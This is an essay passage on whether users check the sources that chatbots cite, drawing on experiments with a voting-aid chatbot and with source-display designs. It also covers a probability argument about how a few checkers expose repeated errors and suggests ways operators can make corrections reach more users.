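A voter can still learn from a chatbot without opening its sources. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments in which young adults used a chatbot that retrieved official party documents. The chatbot improved their knowledge of party positions and had weaker effects on how they rated the parties and whom they preferred. Those weaker effects are encouraging for anyone who worries that such tools will steer votes. But people who read only the answers will also learn any mistakes in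 them, and wahl.chat's answers differed from the parties' own in a quarter of cases.

### Making a check cheaper

If most people won't open a page, the operator can bring the evidence to them. The answer about the Harbour Party could show this beside the claim:

> **Harbour Party manifesto, page 41:** "We will cap rent increases at 3% a year in social housing."

A reader could then notice, without clicking, that the chatbot had left out "in social housing". Schreieder and colleagues note that citations within the text let readers check individual claims, while quotations and highlighting also show which words are supposed to support the claim.

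He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested several ways of displaying sources. They had 372 Americans write short essays on policy questions, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. Each person saw one of four displays, all of which gave the page's title, its domain and a snippet of text:

| Display | Sources opened per person | Total reading time |
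|---|---|---|
| List hidden behind a button | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Card that appears on hovering | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| List below each answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar aligned with the text | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The task required at least four sources, and people cited about 5.5 on average, which means many of them cited pages they had never opened. The hidden list led to the most clicks, probably because readers had to click to see any details. Clicks are therefore a poor measure of a design that shows the evidence, since readers can compare a claim with a snippet without opening the source.

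The sidebar helped most when there were many sources. A language model graded how well each essay combined its sources. The fitted results imply that the sidebar led to lower grades than the hidden list when the chatbot gave few citations, but higher grades once it had given more than about 22, and the average was about 26. None of the displays significantly changed how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they thought it was, so a survey of users' opinions alone would have missed the difference.

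He and Liu's experiment can't show what effect the snippet or the publisher's name had, because every display included both. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees mock-ups in which clicking a citation opened a panel with excerpts from the cited page. Interviews like these can show what people find useful, but not how often they would check sources.

None of these studies tested marking sentences that have no citation. Such marks would be easy to add and would direct readers to the claims with no visible support. But readers might assume that every unmarked sentence has been verified, when the software has only checked that it has a link. A label such as "no source given" describes a missing citation more accurately than a warning colour. An operator could test the label by planting errors in both cited and uncited sentences and counting how many errors readers find with and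 without it.

### Whether a few checkers are enough

Most newspaper readers never check a reporter's sources either. They benefit from the few who do, because a published correction embarrasses the newspaper and makes it more careful. On this view, citations can be useful even with a 1% click rate. Journalists, researchers and rival parties can follow the links on other readers' behalf, and the Harbour Party has a strong motive to check what a chatbot writes about its manifesto. Citations make it easier for all of them to prove errors.

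The argument is strongest when many people see the same answer. If each of *n* readers independently has a chance *c* of opening the source, then

chance that at least one reader opens it = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

With *c* at 1%, the chance that at least one reader opens the link is over 99% for an answer that 500 people read, but only 18% for one that 20 people read. A chatbot often writes a new answer for each user, and if an error appears in only one conversation, there is a 1% chance that the reader will open the link. That reader must also notice and report the error, and the operator must fix it. A few people who check links are therefore much more likely to expose a mistake that a chatbot keeps repeating, such as an outdated deadline, than a distortion that appears only once.

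The formula also assumes that checkers are spread evenly among readers. According to *The Decision to Verify*, whether someone checks depends mainly on the person. Men, liberals and people in cities checked more often in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, although the sample was small. If people who check more also ask different questions from other readers, errors in the answers those other readers get could go unnoticed for longer. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who understood chatbots better didn't check more often, but they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong.

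An operator can make the few readers who check citations more effective. A manifesto chatbot could store and reuse its answers to common questions, so that one correction reaches everyone who asks later. It could also give each answer a permanent link, put a button for reporting errors beside every citation, and publish the corrections. For answers that only one person will see, the operator has to check a random sample itself.
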